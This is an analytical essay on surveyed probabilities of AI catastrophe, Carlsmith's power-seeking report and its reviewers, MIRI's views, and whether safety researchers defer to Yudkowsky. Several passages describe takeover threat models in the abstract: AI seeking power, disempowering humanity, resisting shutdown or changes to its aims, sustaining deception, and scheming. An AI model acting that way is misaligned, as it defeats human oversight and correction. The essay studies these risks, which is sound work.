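With only five answers, the mean and median limit what each person could have answered. The answers add up to 400 percentage points, and the middle one is 70. The two below it cannot exceed 70 each, so the two above it total at least 190. Since no answer can exceed 100, both of those were at least 90%. The two lowest answers must then total at least 130, so both were at least 60%. If Bensinger had rounded the mean up from 75%, the lowest answer could have been as low as 35%.

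MIRI staff evidently disagreed among themselves. Someone at 65% gives humanity a 35% chance of avoiding the loss, and someone at 95% gives it 5%. But if the mean is exact, even the least worried of the five gave at least 60%, while at least half of the 22 respondents from other organisations gave 26% or less.

Five of the 17 people Bensinger contacted at MIRI responded, which is a small sample. He removed the names, so it is unclear whether Yudkowsky was one of them. The MIRI estimates that Aird knew of in 2020 were also lower, at around 40 to 50%.

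### A forecast from 2017

Bensinger had expected other researchers' views to be closer to MIRI's than they were. In 2017, after a discussion with a researcher outside MIRI whom he trusted, he forecast that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would see a more than 10% chance that the future would permanently lose much of its value because researchers failed to solve one or more technical safety problems. He thought this was reasonably close to the safety-research question in his 2021 survey.

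Bensinger checked the forecast in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* against the respondents who named one of those organisations and described themselves as technical safety or strategy researchers. Only 11 of the 19, or 58%, had answered above 10%. Among technical safety researchers alone, it was 10 of 15, or 67%. Bensinger thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but he took the result as a reason to doubt his original claim and said he should have hedged more when he repeated it.

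If 80% of researchers had held that view and the respondents had been a random sample of them, 11 or fewer out of 19 would have held it about 2% of the time, and 10 or fewer out of 15 about 16% of the time. The shortfall among technical researchers could therefore easily be chance, though the respondents were not a random sample.

The result also depends heavily on the exact threshold. Bensinger's list of identical answers includes two technical safety researchers, one at FHI and one at CHAI, who answered exactly 10%. If the forecast had been about people who answered *at least* 10%, at least 13 of the 19 would have qualified, and at least 12 of the 15 technical researchers, which is exactly 80%.

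However, the count includes MIRI staff, who were the most likely to answer above 10%. If all five were among the 19 and did so, only 6 of the other 14 (43%) did. A 10% threshold is also a low bar for agreement with MIRI. A researcher who answered 15% would have counted towards the forecast, even though all five MIRI respondents probably thought the danger was far greater.

### A limit on the single-AI scenario

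In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the third quartile for single-AI takeover was 20%, so at least three quarters of those who answered the question gave the scenario 20% or less.

This also limits how likely they thought a single-AI takeover was overall. A person who gave the scenario 20% would put its overall probability at 20% if they were certain of an AI catastrophe, and lower if they were not. The answers of at least three quarters of respondents therefore imply an overall probability of 20% or below, less than a third of respondent A's 63%.

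The organisers gave the median for the overall risk separately, which allows a tighter limit for some respondents. At least half put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or less. Three quarters gave the single-AI scenario at most a 20% chance if such a catastrophe occurred, so at least a quarter must meet both conditions. They put a single-AI takeover at no more than 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, the same as respondent B. This assumes that the people who skipped the single-AI scenario were few, or resembled the others.

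These results don't show how far respondents were from MIRI's view, because MIRI's figure for the scenario is missing. Only one respondent is known to have worked there, and the individual answers are private. If MIRI staff would have given single-AI takeover 60%, then at least three quarters of respondents gave it a third of that or less. If they would have given it 25%, the disagreement about how a catastrophe would happen would be small, and MIRI would differ from the respondents mainly on the size of the risk.

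A figure well above 20% is more likely, since MIRI's published arguments focus on one system gaining a decisive strategic advantage. But some MIRI staff may have found the survey's option too narrow, because it required goals "hostile to humanity". Nate Soares of MIRI described a dangerous AI as one with neither love nor hatred for humanity, and a literal reader might have put that AI under "other scenarios".

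The outliers who gave the single-AI scenario 70% or more shared respondent A's view of the route to catastrophe, but nobody outside the organising team knows whether any of them worked at MIRI.

### The reviewers of Carlsmith's report

Named researchers also published estimates in 2021. Joe Carlsmith, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, had written the analysis that Bensinger thought too confident. Carlsmith estimated the risk by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. He had in mind systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. He divided the route to catastrophe into six steps and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

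1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that do not seek power in this way are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power and cause high-impact failures (65%).
5. The failures grow until humanity loses its power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

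Multiplying the six probabilities in Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) gives about 5%. In the comments, Bensinger objected that the world looked to him like one in which such a catastrophe would happen. Carlsmith replied with the example of an invented forecaster, Bob, who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. Even if Bob is about to be right, the world may look no different beforehand, and it is still reasonable to think he is probably wrong.

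Open Philanthropy asked for outside reviews of the draft. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the reviews whose writers agreed to publication, with a table of their estimates. Ten of them date from 2021.

| Reviewer | Step 1: possible by 2070 | Step 3: alignment is much harder | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares (MIRI) | 85% | 95% | above 77% |
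| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 65% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 70% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 30% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 80% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | no answer | below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.00002% |

The median is 2%, but the mean is about 16% because Soares and Kokotajlo gave much higher estimates than everyone else. Thorstad's estimate is one in five million. Soares estimated the third step assuming only the first, so his 95% is not quite comparable with the others.

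Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, who included philosophers and an academic computer scientist, so they were not a sample of alignment researchers. Their figures also exclude catastrophes after 2070 and those from causes other than power-seeking AI, so the figures should be lower than answers to Bensinger's questions. But these limits applied equally to Soares and the other nine, so they cannot account for the gap between his figure and theirs. Kokotajlo, who did not work at MIRI, gave a figure much closer to Soares's than to Carlsmith's.

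A comparison for 2021 should exclude two reviews that Carlsmith added later, Eli Lifland's in 2022 (an estimate of 30%) and Ben Levinstein's in 2023 (12%). Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10% about a year after the draft.

### Why Soares was so far from Carlsmith

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, shortened Carlsmith's argument to three steps. He assigned a probability of 85% to the relevant systems becoming possible by 2070, 95% to alignment being comparatively hard, and 95% to the resulting systems disempowering humanity. The product is 77%, and most of the remaining 23% came from the chance that humanity has more time than he expected.

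Soares's and Carlsmith's different timelines explain little of the gap between their estimates. If Soares had used Carlsmith's 65% for the first step, his total would still have been about 59%. If Carlsmith had used Soares's 85%, his total would have risen from about 5% to about 7%. Soares put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 90% if such systems become possible by then, and Carlsmith put it at about 8%.

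Soares suspected that even 77% was too low, partly because of what he called the multi-stage fallacy. Someone who divides an event into many steps tends to give each one a moderate probability, without fully imagining that the earlier steps have already happened. Six steps at 80% each multiply to only 26%. Kokotajlo shared this worry. His own six estimates multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The fallacy does not explain every low figure. Thorstad's came mostly from two very low answers, 0.1% for the third step and 0.5% for the fifth, and he was sceptical that AI would disempower humanity permanently.

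Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about how well people would respond to danger. Soares expected that if developers found an AI system drawing up plans to kill everyone, they would retrain it until the plans no longer appeared, despite warnings that this might remove only the visible signs. Carlsmith thought the discovery would cause much more alarm than Soares expected. He pointed out that fear of new technology can lead to overcaution, as with nuclear power, and that this could help.

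Soares and Carlsmith also had different expectations about time. Soares thought alignment did not have to be exceptionally difficult, only too hard to finish between when the first team had a sufficiently capable AI and when someone deployed one. He wrote that hoping it would be easy was like hoping one's code would have no bugs. Carlsmith expected years of useful experiments on systems already advanced enough to show the real problem, with increasing help from weaker AI tools.

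Soares also explained why he expected abilities to jump. He argued that someone who understands protein folding well enough to get 90% of the way to designing a working nanomachine does not get a machine with 90% of the effect. Carlsmith replied that early aeroplanes could travel only a few hundred feet, and took years of improvement to cross the Atlantic. Soares granted that a nearly complete design would allow impressive things, but said it would not get anyone 90% of the way to saving the world. Carlsmith found another of Soares's examples more convincing, that 100,000 hours from trained software engineers can achieve things that a million hours from six-year-olds cannot.

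Carlsmith guessed that no single disagreement explained the gap between his estimate and Soares's. He gave more weight than Soares to optimistic answers on many questions, including how easy alignment is, how sudden takeoff would be and how competent institutions are. Where Soares gave a step a probability above 90%, Carlsmith often thought "no" was a serious possibility, and these differences compounded because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together.

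### Takeoff speed in the late-2021 conversations

From September to November 2021, MIRI researchers and people from other groups debated these questions in online chats, which MIRI published nearly unedited. According to MIRI's summaries, Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build AGI or how far away it was. He thought that when someone worked out how to build it, AGI would probably come as a surprise and progress very quickly to abilities that could save or destroy the world.

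Christiano replied that the technology essentially existed already, in systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He said developers only had to scale it up with more computing power over the coming decades, and its effects would increase gradually and predictably. The two also returned to their dispute over whether early prototypes would have little impact. Their disagreement about speed was large and explicit but not absolute, since Christiano gave an abrupt takeoff a one-in-three chance.

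Richard Ngo objected to a different part of the theory. His second exchange with Yudkowsky began with Ngo's view that Yudkowsky's early writing on recursive self-improvement had the wrong focus, and that Yudkowsky was wrong about "consequentialism" for a related reason. Yudkowsky used the word to mean a process that searches through possible courses of action and selects the ones that score highly. He thought any AI powerful enough to prevent others from destroying the world would have to work this way and would be very dangerous by default.

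Soares explained the danger by comparing such an AI's plan to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target. The beam must pass through fog and past mirrors, so the plan needs ways to refocus and redirect it. Trying to switch the AI off is like scattering the beam, and trying to change its aims is like putting a mirror in its way. A plan that corrects for every other interference would tend to correct for these too.

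Ngo doubted that this concept would help much in predicting what such an AI would be like. He expected more specialised AI systems to surpass humans in many kinds of scientific research, and he was optimistic about training systems on limited tasks with human feedback. He therefore disagreed with MIRI about the difficulty of alignment as well as the path to AGI. MIRI's summaries give no probability of catastrophe from Ngo, Christiano or Yudkowsky, so none of them can be placed exactly on the scale Soares used.

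Yudkowsky's pessimism is clear even without a numerical estimate. He called the situation "incredibly grim" because he thought the field had made almost no progress on alignment and he had no promising ideas of his own. He said success would need something to go better than his understanding of the world predicted, which he called, with deliberate exaggeration, a "miracle".

In its index of the conversations, MIRI describes Soares's comments on Carlsmith as a good summary of the leadership's qualitative views. Those views depended less on a very fast takeoff than the classic picture did. Soares thought a dangerous AI might become more dangerous surprisingly quickly by improving itself once people lost control of it. He neither relied on nor ruled out the idea that weaker AI would speed up AI research beforehand. Such help might determine whether the final period lasted three months or three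 years, but he thought its length mattered much less for survival than how well prepared people were when it began.

So a researcher who rejected a takeoff lasting days could still agree with Soares about the overall risk. Speed mattered more to others. Aschenbrenner thought people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily unless AI improved explosively or many systems kept up a deception together for a long time. His estimate was 0.5% partly because he thought both were unlikely.

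### MIRI's later statements

Yudkowsky's public statements became bleaker after 2021. In a 2022 April Fools' Day post on LessWrong that was only partly a joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". In a 2023 *Time* article, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs.

Yudkowsky and Soares published the fullest statement of their view in September 2025, in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die. This claim is conditional, so it isn't directly comparable with Soares's 77%. Someone who is 95% sure of it, but thinks governments have an even chance of preventing anyone from building such a system, would put the risk from such a system at 47.5%.

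A month before the book came out, a LessWrong post reported that Yudkowsky advised against using "p(doom)", the community's slang for a person's probability of catastrophe. Surveys still ask for one. The median among attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security was 25%, far below the answers of the five MIRI respondents in 2021. One critic of the summit survey thought a better test of its range of opinion would be whether the organisers had invited the strongest dissenters from each camp, and suggested Yudkowsky as one of the two from MIRI's.

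## Whether the spread refutes the charge of deference

The spread of answers in 2020 and 2021 is good evidence that alignment researchers did not simply adopt MIRI's conclusions, but only weak evidence that they thought independently, because founders can also shape a field through its questions, its vocabulary and the people it attracts. Only one survey directly asked people whom they deferred to, and it was about when advanced AI will arrive. Its results suggest that many relied on others, though more on researchers associated with Open Philanthropy than on Yudkowsky.

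### The charge and its forms

Deference means holding a view because someone else holds it, not because of one's own assessment of the reasons. Critics say that alignment researchers defer to the founders of the field, usually Yudkowsky and sometimes Bostrom as well. In the strong form of the charge, researchers have adopted the founders' conclusions about how likely a catastrophe is and how it would happen. Weaker forms describe kinds of influence that leave people free to disagree about the conclusions:

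- *Questions*: the founders decided which problems the field works on.
- *Vocabulary*: researchers think in concepts that the founders supplied, such as superintelligence and takeoff.
- *Membership*: people join only if the founders' writing persuades them or if existing members approve of them.

The hostile essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* comes close to the strong form of the charge. Its author attributes one picture to the whole group: computers will take over within a few decades at most, a superintelligence will pursue whatever goals its makers programmed into it, and it will probably eliminate humanity as a result. For the full argument, the author refers readers to Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's book. But people may share a picture because they examined the argument and found it sound, so the charge also needs evidence about how they came to believe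 it. The description is also too uniform for the researchers who answered in 2020. Assuming an AI catastrophe, the median respondent gave misaligned AI only a 50% chance of being the cause.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) view the same community differently in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which they wrote to answer critics who say the work of their AI company, Mechanize, will destroy the world. They found no standard argument to respond to and no text that unified the community, but they found "a central figure: Eliezer Yudkowsky". A community can have a central figure without agreeing with him, so this finding is closer to the weaker forms of the charge.

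*Intellectual diversity in AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised concerns about the field's membership and vocabulary. It said that people in the field tend to treat outsiders as not worth talking to until they understand the basic premises, meaning roughly "all of Superintelligence and some of Yudkowsky", because nobody wants to keep explaining why one cannot just unplug the machine. It argued that mandatory reading makes a field more homogeneous and its members more likely to make the same mistakes. It also suggested that someone whose first encounter with the subject involved "foom" might think differently ever after, even if they rejected the idea.

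Newcomers to other sciences accept a great deal of existing work, and the author granted that nobody takes seriously a biologist who relies on Lamarck. The author thought AI safety was different because it is young and has few testable facts. Much of its progress consists of people describing new ways that AI might develop, and that work goes better when people start from different places.

### Garfinkel's post and the replies

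The most detailed case came from within the field, in Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a response to Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post. Garfinkel, one of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He suspected that "excessive deference to some highly visible intellectuals" had made many people more frightened than they needed to be. Some deferred to Yudkowsky directly, and others to people who had deferred to him. Garfinkel feared that this would distort decisions about which risks to work on, harm people's mental health and make the community look irrational.

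Garfinkel claimed that people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject. He did not accuse Yudkowsky of asking for deference. He noted that Yudkowsky had explained his reasoning at great length so that others could judge it, and had often warned against too much deference.

Garfinkel based this claim on Yudkowsky's past forecasts. At about the age of twenty, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he apparently thought that his small team could build an AI that surpassed humans by around 2008 or 2010. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he expected a fast takeoff that would need little computing power. Garfinkel thought that a decade of progress driven by huge amounts of computing power and data had counted against this last forecast.

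Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked unfavourable examples and that a fair survey of Yudkowsky's forecasts would look better. In reflections he posted after the discussion, he conceded that he had not properly supported his main claim. He had set the poor forecasts against Yudkowsky's unusual experience and early insight, but had not explained how much weight each should have.

Richard Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky the previous year, thought Garfinkel's post went much too far. He replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that most people with clean records have never made a large claim. He also thought that, for broad forecasts, deferring to someone is useful mainly for learning which ideas to take seriously, more than which probabilities to put on them. The effective altruism community had moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's views over ten years, and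 Ngo considered that better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. However, this evidence is circular if people moved because they were deferring to Yudkowsky.

Garfinkel answered that a person can be an unusually original thinker without having unusually reliable probabilities. His readers no longer disputed that AI risk should be taken seriously, so what mattered now was whether the risk was 5% or 99%. In Rohin Shah's example, preventing a deadly pandemic matters in only one world out of 10,000 if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, but it keeps more than half its value if the figure is below 50%. Someone who chooses between the two causes using Yudkowsky's estimate, as Shah understood it, could therefore underestimate the value of pandemic prevention by a factor of several thousand.

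Ngo objected that Shah had taken one number out of a larger view. Yudkowsky also seemed to think that more money could do very little about AI, and anyone who adopts his estimate of the danger should adopt that too. Ngo would defer to a person's whole worldview, after correcting for overconfidence. He gave the example of an organisation whose value depends on whether Yudkowsky is right about a few claims, to which Yudkowsky gives 90% and Ngo 10%. Ngo halved the 90% to 45%, gave it 30% of the weight, and gave his own 10% the other 70%:

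0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%.

That is about twice as high as his own figure, a small difference by the standards of such decisions.

Probability surveys can measure, at least in part, the kind of deference that worried Garfinkel, but not the kind that Ngo recommended. If researchers had relied on Yudkowsky to decide that misaligned AI was worth devoting their careers to, and had then worked out the probabilities for themselves, their answers could have had the same spread that Bensinger found.

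Participants in this dispute hardly used the 2020–2021 surveys. As evidence that the founders had been overconfident, Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky's arguments had focused on a specific scenario to which most researchers now gave less weight than when they entered the field. His claim closely matches the 69% finding from the scenario survey, which was very probably his source. Burden and colleagues, including Sam Clarke, cite the same survey to show that researchers disagree about which scenarios are likely, in an account of how the field came to question its early assumptions. Neither concluded from the surveys that researchers had not deferred.

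### The argument from spread

Anyone who wants to use the surveys to defend the field can argue as follows:

1. If researchers uniformly deferred to the founders, their answers would cluster near the founders' answers.
2. Their answers do not cluster there.
3. Therefore researchers did not uniformly defer to the founders.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion is true if both premises are. The second premise has good support. Answers to Bensinger's questions ranged from about 2% to 98%, and at least three quarters of those who estimated the single-AI scenario in 2020 gave it 20% or less.

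These figures also limit how many people could have deferred completely. The five MIRI respondents averaged 80% on Bensinger's intent question, and probably all gave at least 60%. The 22 respondents who named another employer averaged 28%, for a total of about 616 percentage points. Eleven answers of 60% would total 660, so at most ten of the 22 can have answered at MIRI's level. On the single-AI scenario, if the founders would have said more than 20%, at most a quarter of respondents can have copied them.

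The first premise is less secure, because in 2020 and 2021 there was no single founders' estimate to copy. Yudkowsky recalled that his estimate had been around 50% in the early 2010s, and by 2022 he was publicly expressing near certainty. Two loyal followers who had formed their impressions of his view ten years apart might have answered 50% and 95%. Deference could therefore explain part of the spread among the high answers, but not the many answers of 10% or less.

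People can also defer in part. As in Ngo's example, a researcher who gives a weight *w* to the founder's estimate will answer

*w* × founder's estimate + (1 − *w*) × own estimate.

Suppose the founder's estimate is 80% and the researcher's own is 5%. If the researcher gives the founder's estimate 30% weight, the answer is 24% + 3.5% = 27.5%, the same as that of a colleague who ignores the founder and arrives at 27.5% alone. Even if everyone gave the founder's estimate 50% weight, their answers would still be spread half as widely as their own estimates.

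The formula does set an upper limit on the weight. A respondent's own estimate can't be below zero, so the weight can't exceed the respondent's answer divided by the founder's estimate. If the founder's estimate is 80%, an answer of 2% allows a weight of at most 2.5%, an answer of 10% allows 12.5%, and an answer of 26% allows 32.5%. At least half of the 22 respondents outside MIRI answered 26% or less, so if they combined views in roughly this way, those respondents gave MIRI's view at most about a third of the weight. A third would still be a lot of influence for one small institute.

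The argument therefore counts against the strong form of the charge but not the weaker forms, because a person can answer 2% or 98% to a question that Yudkowsky was the first to ask and still explain the answer in his vocabulary.

### Following someone other than the founders

Answers would also spread out if researchers deferred to different leaders. If a third of the field copied Bostrom, a third copied Christiano and a third copied somebody else, their answers would differ widely even though none of them had thought for themselves.

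The options in the scenario survey make deference a reasonable worry. Bostrom and Christiano supplied three of the five named options. For the other two, war and misuse, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* refers readers to a 2018 work by Dafoe and a 2016 work by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Four authors thus supplied or shaped all five options. The organisers expected leading researchers to influence everyone else, which was one reason they made the full range of views public.

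The list of options may also partly explain why the medians for the five scenarios are nearly equal. People may give some probability to every item in a questionnaire because it is listed, which would pull the medians towards each other.

If each respondent had copied one leader, Bostrom's followers would have given the single-AI scenario a high probability and the rest low ones, while Christiano's followers would have favoured his two scenarios. The weak correlations that Clarke reported make such camps unlikely, though respondents could have blended several leaders' views in different proportions.

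The 20% median for "other scenarios" is better evidence of independent thought, because most of the scenarios respondents described there could not have come from the founders' published work. But respondents might have heard them from colleagues. The median is also only slightly above an equal one-sixth share, and someone with no particular scenario in mind can reasonably leave a fifth of the probability for scenarios nobody has thought of yet.

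Respondents' low confidence also counts against the strong form. In Garfinkel's reading, the founders' early writing treated the case for AI risk as close to decisive. People who had adopted the founders' conclusions whole should have adopted some of that confidence, but the median respondent rated their certainty at 2 out of 6. Low confidence does not establish independence, though, because someone who knows they have relied on another person's judgement might also choose a 2.

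### People who never joined

The surveys went to people who already worked on AI risk, which left out anyone who read the founders' arguments, found them absurd and went into another line of work. Those people would mostly have given very low estimates.

Suppose 1,000 people read the arguments and think about them without deferring to anyone. Seven hundred conclude that the risk is below 1%, and the other 300 arrive at estimates from 2% to 98%. If only the 300 take jobs in the field, a survey of the field will find wide disagreement and nobody who dismisses the danger. The sceptics would be missing because they did not join the field, not because of deference, and the 300 answers would not represent the judgement of everyone who had considered the matter.

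Two of Carlsmith's reviewers gave tiny estimates, and AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers in general found lower medians. Both results suggest that such people exist, though many of those AI researchers may never have studied the arguments closely.

If joining the field depends on agreement with the founders, the surveys should show less disagreement than there is among everyone who has heard the case. The founders' influence could then be large even though the remaining spread is wide. One reply to *Intellectual diversity in AI safety* disputes the premise. It pointed out that Stuart Russell, Dario Amodei, Christiano and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI all knew the founders' views and accepted only parts of them, so agreement could not be a condition of joining.

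Another commenter, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, had started in the field before reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and had disliked MIRI's approach. This person did not simply reject Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's views, and thought that many of their intuitions could be fixed fairly easily to allow for AI systems that make errors. The post's author thought that people with this history were rare, but nobody has counted them.

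Membership also depends on friends, funders and employers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field whose members often live, work and socialise together in a few cities and publish on websites they run themselves. A researcher who was recruiting told Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, funds much of the field and is also Transformer's main funder.

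The reporter says that many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing with drawing them into the field, but also mentions more recent influences. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the popularity of one research area to the leaders of the AI company Anthropic and to associated grant-makers. These observations come from the mid-2020s, when the field was much larger, so they are only indirect evidence about the people who answered the surveys in 2020 and 2021.

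### Disagreement on top of shared assumptions

Two researchers can give very different estimates that depend on the same premise. Suppose one estimates the risk at 10% and the other at 60%, and both assume that highly capable AI systems will tend to seek power. If that premise has only an even chance of being true, and there is no risk without it, their estimates should be half as high, at 5% and 30%. No one could detect this error from the sixfold difference between them.

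Burden and colleagues describe researchers who did examine the premises of the classic single-AI story. Besides Christiano's case against sudden progress, they cite a study in which AI Impacts looked for past technologies that had advanced in sudden jumps and found few. Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI might consist of many limited services instead of one general agent.

Garfinkel disputed the argument that AI systems will seek resources and resist being switched off because most possible goals would give them reason to. He observed that most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, yet passengers need not worry, because engineers do not choose designs at random. He argued that the behaviour of AI systems likewise depends on which ones people select, and that people will try to select safe ones.

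These criticisms are hard to reconcile with the claim that the field never questioned its founders. But Burden and colleagues conclude that the case for existential risk survives them all, because each criticised premise is either unnecessary or still plausible. A defender of the field can say that the conclusion was stronger than the first argument for it, and that the later scenarios, in which AI progresses gradually and humans still lose control, support this. A critic can say that people who had accepted the conclusion on the founders' authority looked for new reasons when the old ones weakened. Garfinkel took the middle position that there may well be a strong argument that does not need a fast takeoff, but that the early confidence was unjustified because the early argument did need one.

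Under both accounts, we would expect what Carlier, Clarke and Schuett found: a group of people who agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about how. The size of the estimates helps a little in telling the accounts apart. Respondents' overall estimates in that survey ran from 0.1% to 100%, so they did not share a precise conclusion. They did share the belief that the risk was worth devoting their careers to, and the survey's organisers had chosen them for that.

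### Deference that fades

A survey taken at one time can also miss deference that has already faded. Newcomers may adopt the founders' view while they learn the subject, then move away from it as they form their own. The finding that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate of the single-AI scenario since their first year fits this account. It fits equally well the organisers' explanation that respondents had learned about other ways a catastrophe could happen.

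If early deference was common, newcomers should have held views closer to the founders' than people with ten years' experience did. The organisers did not publish this comparison. Garfinkel was most worried about new members, who he thought were more inclined to defer and knew less about the range of opinion. His worry is compatible with a wide spread among established researchers.

He also reported that later arguments for a slow takeoff had made a number of people more sympathetic to it. If those people had first believed in a fast takeoff because Yudkowsky did, an argument could still change their minds. But some of them may merely have started deferring to Christiano instead.

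### Whom people say they defer to

A better way to measure deference is to ask people about it. In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke and McCaffary (2023) reported a survey that asked about deference on one question, when advanced AI will arrive. They advertised it on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2022, and 91 users of that forum and LessWrong responded. Respondents named the three people or sources they deferred to most, in order, and could name themselves if they relied on their own impression.

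The two most common responses were the respondent's own view and Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast for Open Philanthropy used comparisons with biological brains to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. Each was at least twice as common as any other response. Daniel Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each appearing at least about twice as often as anyone further down.

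Clarke and McCaffary then tried a score that gave three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. The order changed slightly, but the broad picture stayed the same. They also combined sources whose views rested on similar assumptions, with Yudkowsky and MIRI in one cluster and Cotra, Cotra's report, Christiano and Karnofsky in another, named after Open Philanthropy.

Yudkowsky was therefore one influence among several, well behind Cotra. The results count against the charge that the field took its dates from MIRI, but they support the charge that people took their dates from a small circle, since nearly all the people named most often knew each other's work well. Respondents also gave little weight to outside sources. One commenter was surprised by how few deferred to Metaculus or to AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, but approved.

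Respondents were self-selected forum users, many of whom may not have been researchers. The authors warned that the boundary between deferring and having one's own view is vague. Someone who has read Cotra's report carefully and agrees with it could name either her or themselves. One commenter suspected that people like to say they have their own view, even anonymously, and suggested that the results showed whom people claim to defer to. Another noted that some people named less often may defer to those named more often, in which case there was more deference than the answers show.

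A researcher may also get their beliefs about dates and their beliefs about danger from different people. Cotra had published a detailed quantitative forecast that others could adopt, but there was no equally well-known calculation of the probability of catastrophe when Bensinger ran his survey. Nobody appears to have asked alignment researchers the same question about risk.

Clarke still worried about deference after helping to find this disagreement in 2020. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that only a small fraction of the people who offered a date had worked it out for themselves, and that everyone's knowledge came from perhaps the same ten people. If others treat each date as a separate judgement, they count the same evidence several times and become too confident.

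A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If *n* people make estimates, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent people. For Bensinger's 44 respondents and a correlation of 0.2, that is 44 / 9.6, or fewer than five. The 0.2 is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true errors, but even a modest common influence would leave the average much less reliable than its 44 contributors suggest. The individual answers could still range from 2% to 98%.

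Some of the field's own members have made the same complaint. Among the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, common criticisms of the AI safety movement included insularity and a lack of independent thought, though the interviewees differed widely on which mistakes mattered most.

### Reasonable reliance and groupthink

Deference is often sensible. Garfinkel wrote that if he had ten hours to form a view on an application of nanotechnology, he would not spend them learning the chemistry from scratch while ignoring people who already knew it. Such deference is reasonable when people choose experts for their knowledge and track record, give their views limited weight, and adjust that weight when the experts turn out to be wrong. Groupthink, by contrast, occurs when a group protects its agreement by ignoring or discouraging dissent.

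Agreement alone does not show whether researchers deferred to others or judged for themselves, and other patterns in their answers are more informative. If every researcher had answered 80% to Bensinger's intent question, the cause could have been groupthink, sensible reliance on the same expert, or a good argument that convinced everyone who studied it.

| | If people rely reasonably on experts | If there is groupthink | What the evidence shows |
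|---|---|---|---|
| Who defers | Mostly newcomers and people short of time | Established researchers too | No published comparison of newcomers and veterans |
| Whom they follow | Several experts, including outsiders with good records | The same few insiders | On timelines, several people, mostly insiders |
| Confidence | Modest | High, because everyone seems to agree | Low in the 2020 scenario survey |
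| Private answers | Similar to public ones | More varied than public ones | Wide spread in private; public statements hard to compare |
| After criticism of the leaders | Their influence falls | Members dismiss the criticism | 69% had moved away from the single-AI scenario |

The evidence mostly favours reasonable reliance, with the choice of experts as the main exception. Some outside researchers think the danger of groupthink remains. Transformer quotes a paper that compares studies of "scheming" AI, meaning AI that secretly pursues its own goals, with research on ape language from fifty years earlier. According to the paper, sincere concern about AI might lead researchers to read too much into ambiguous behaviour, and most of the studies came from a small, tight-knit group of overlapping authors. This criticism is about how people interpret experiments, which none of the probability surveys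 tested.

Garfinkel cited the reaction to the "death with dignity" post as one sign that people deferred to Yudkowsky. The post contained no important new argument, he wrote, and the same words from anyone else would have had much less effect. But a reader may reasonably become more worried on learning that a well-informed person has lost hope. The reaction would be a sign of groupthink if readers had adopted Yudkowsky's near certainty without considering how many other well-informed people disagreed with him.

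Ngo pointed to a different danger. A person can report either their own impression of the arguments or the view they hold after allowing for others' opinions. If researchers mostly report the latter, others may defer to people who are themselves deferring, and those who report their own impressions will look like outliers with poor records. Bensinger did not ask respondents which they were reporting. If they gave their own impressions, their disagreement may overstate how differently they would have acted. If they had already allowed for their colleagues' opinions, their own impressions were probably even further apart than the reported 2% and 98%.
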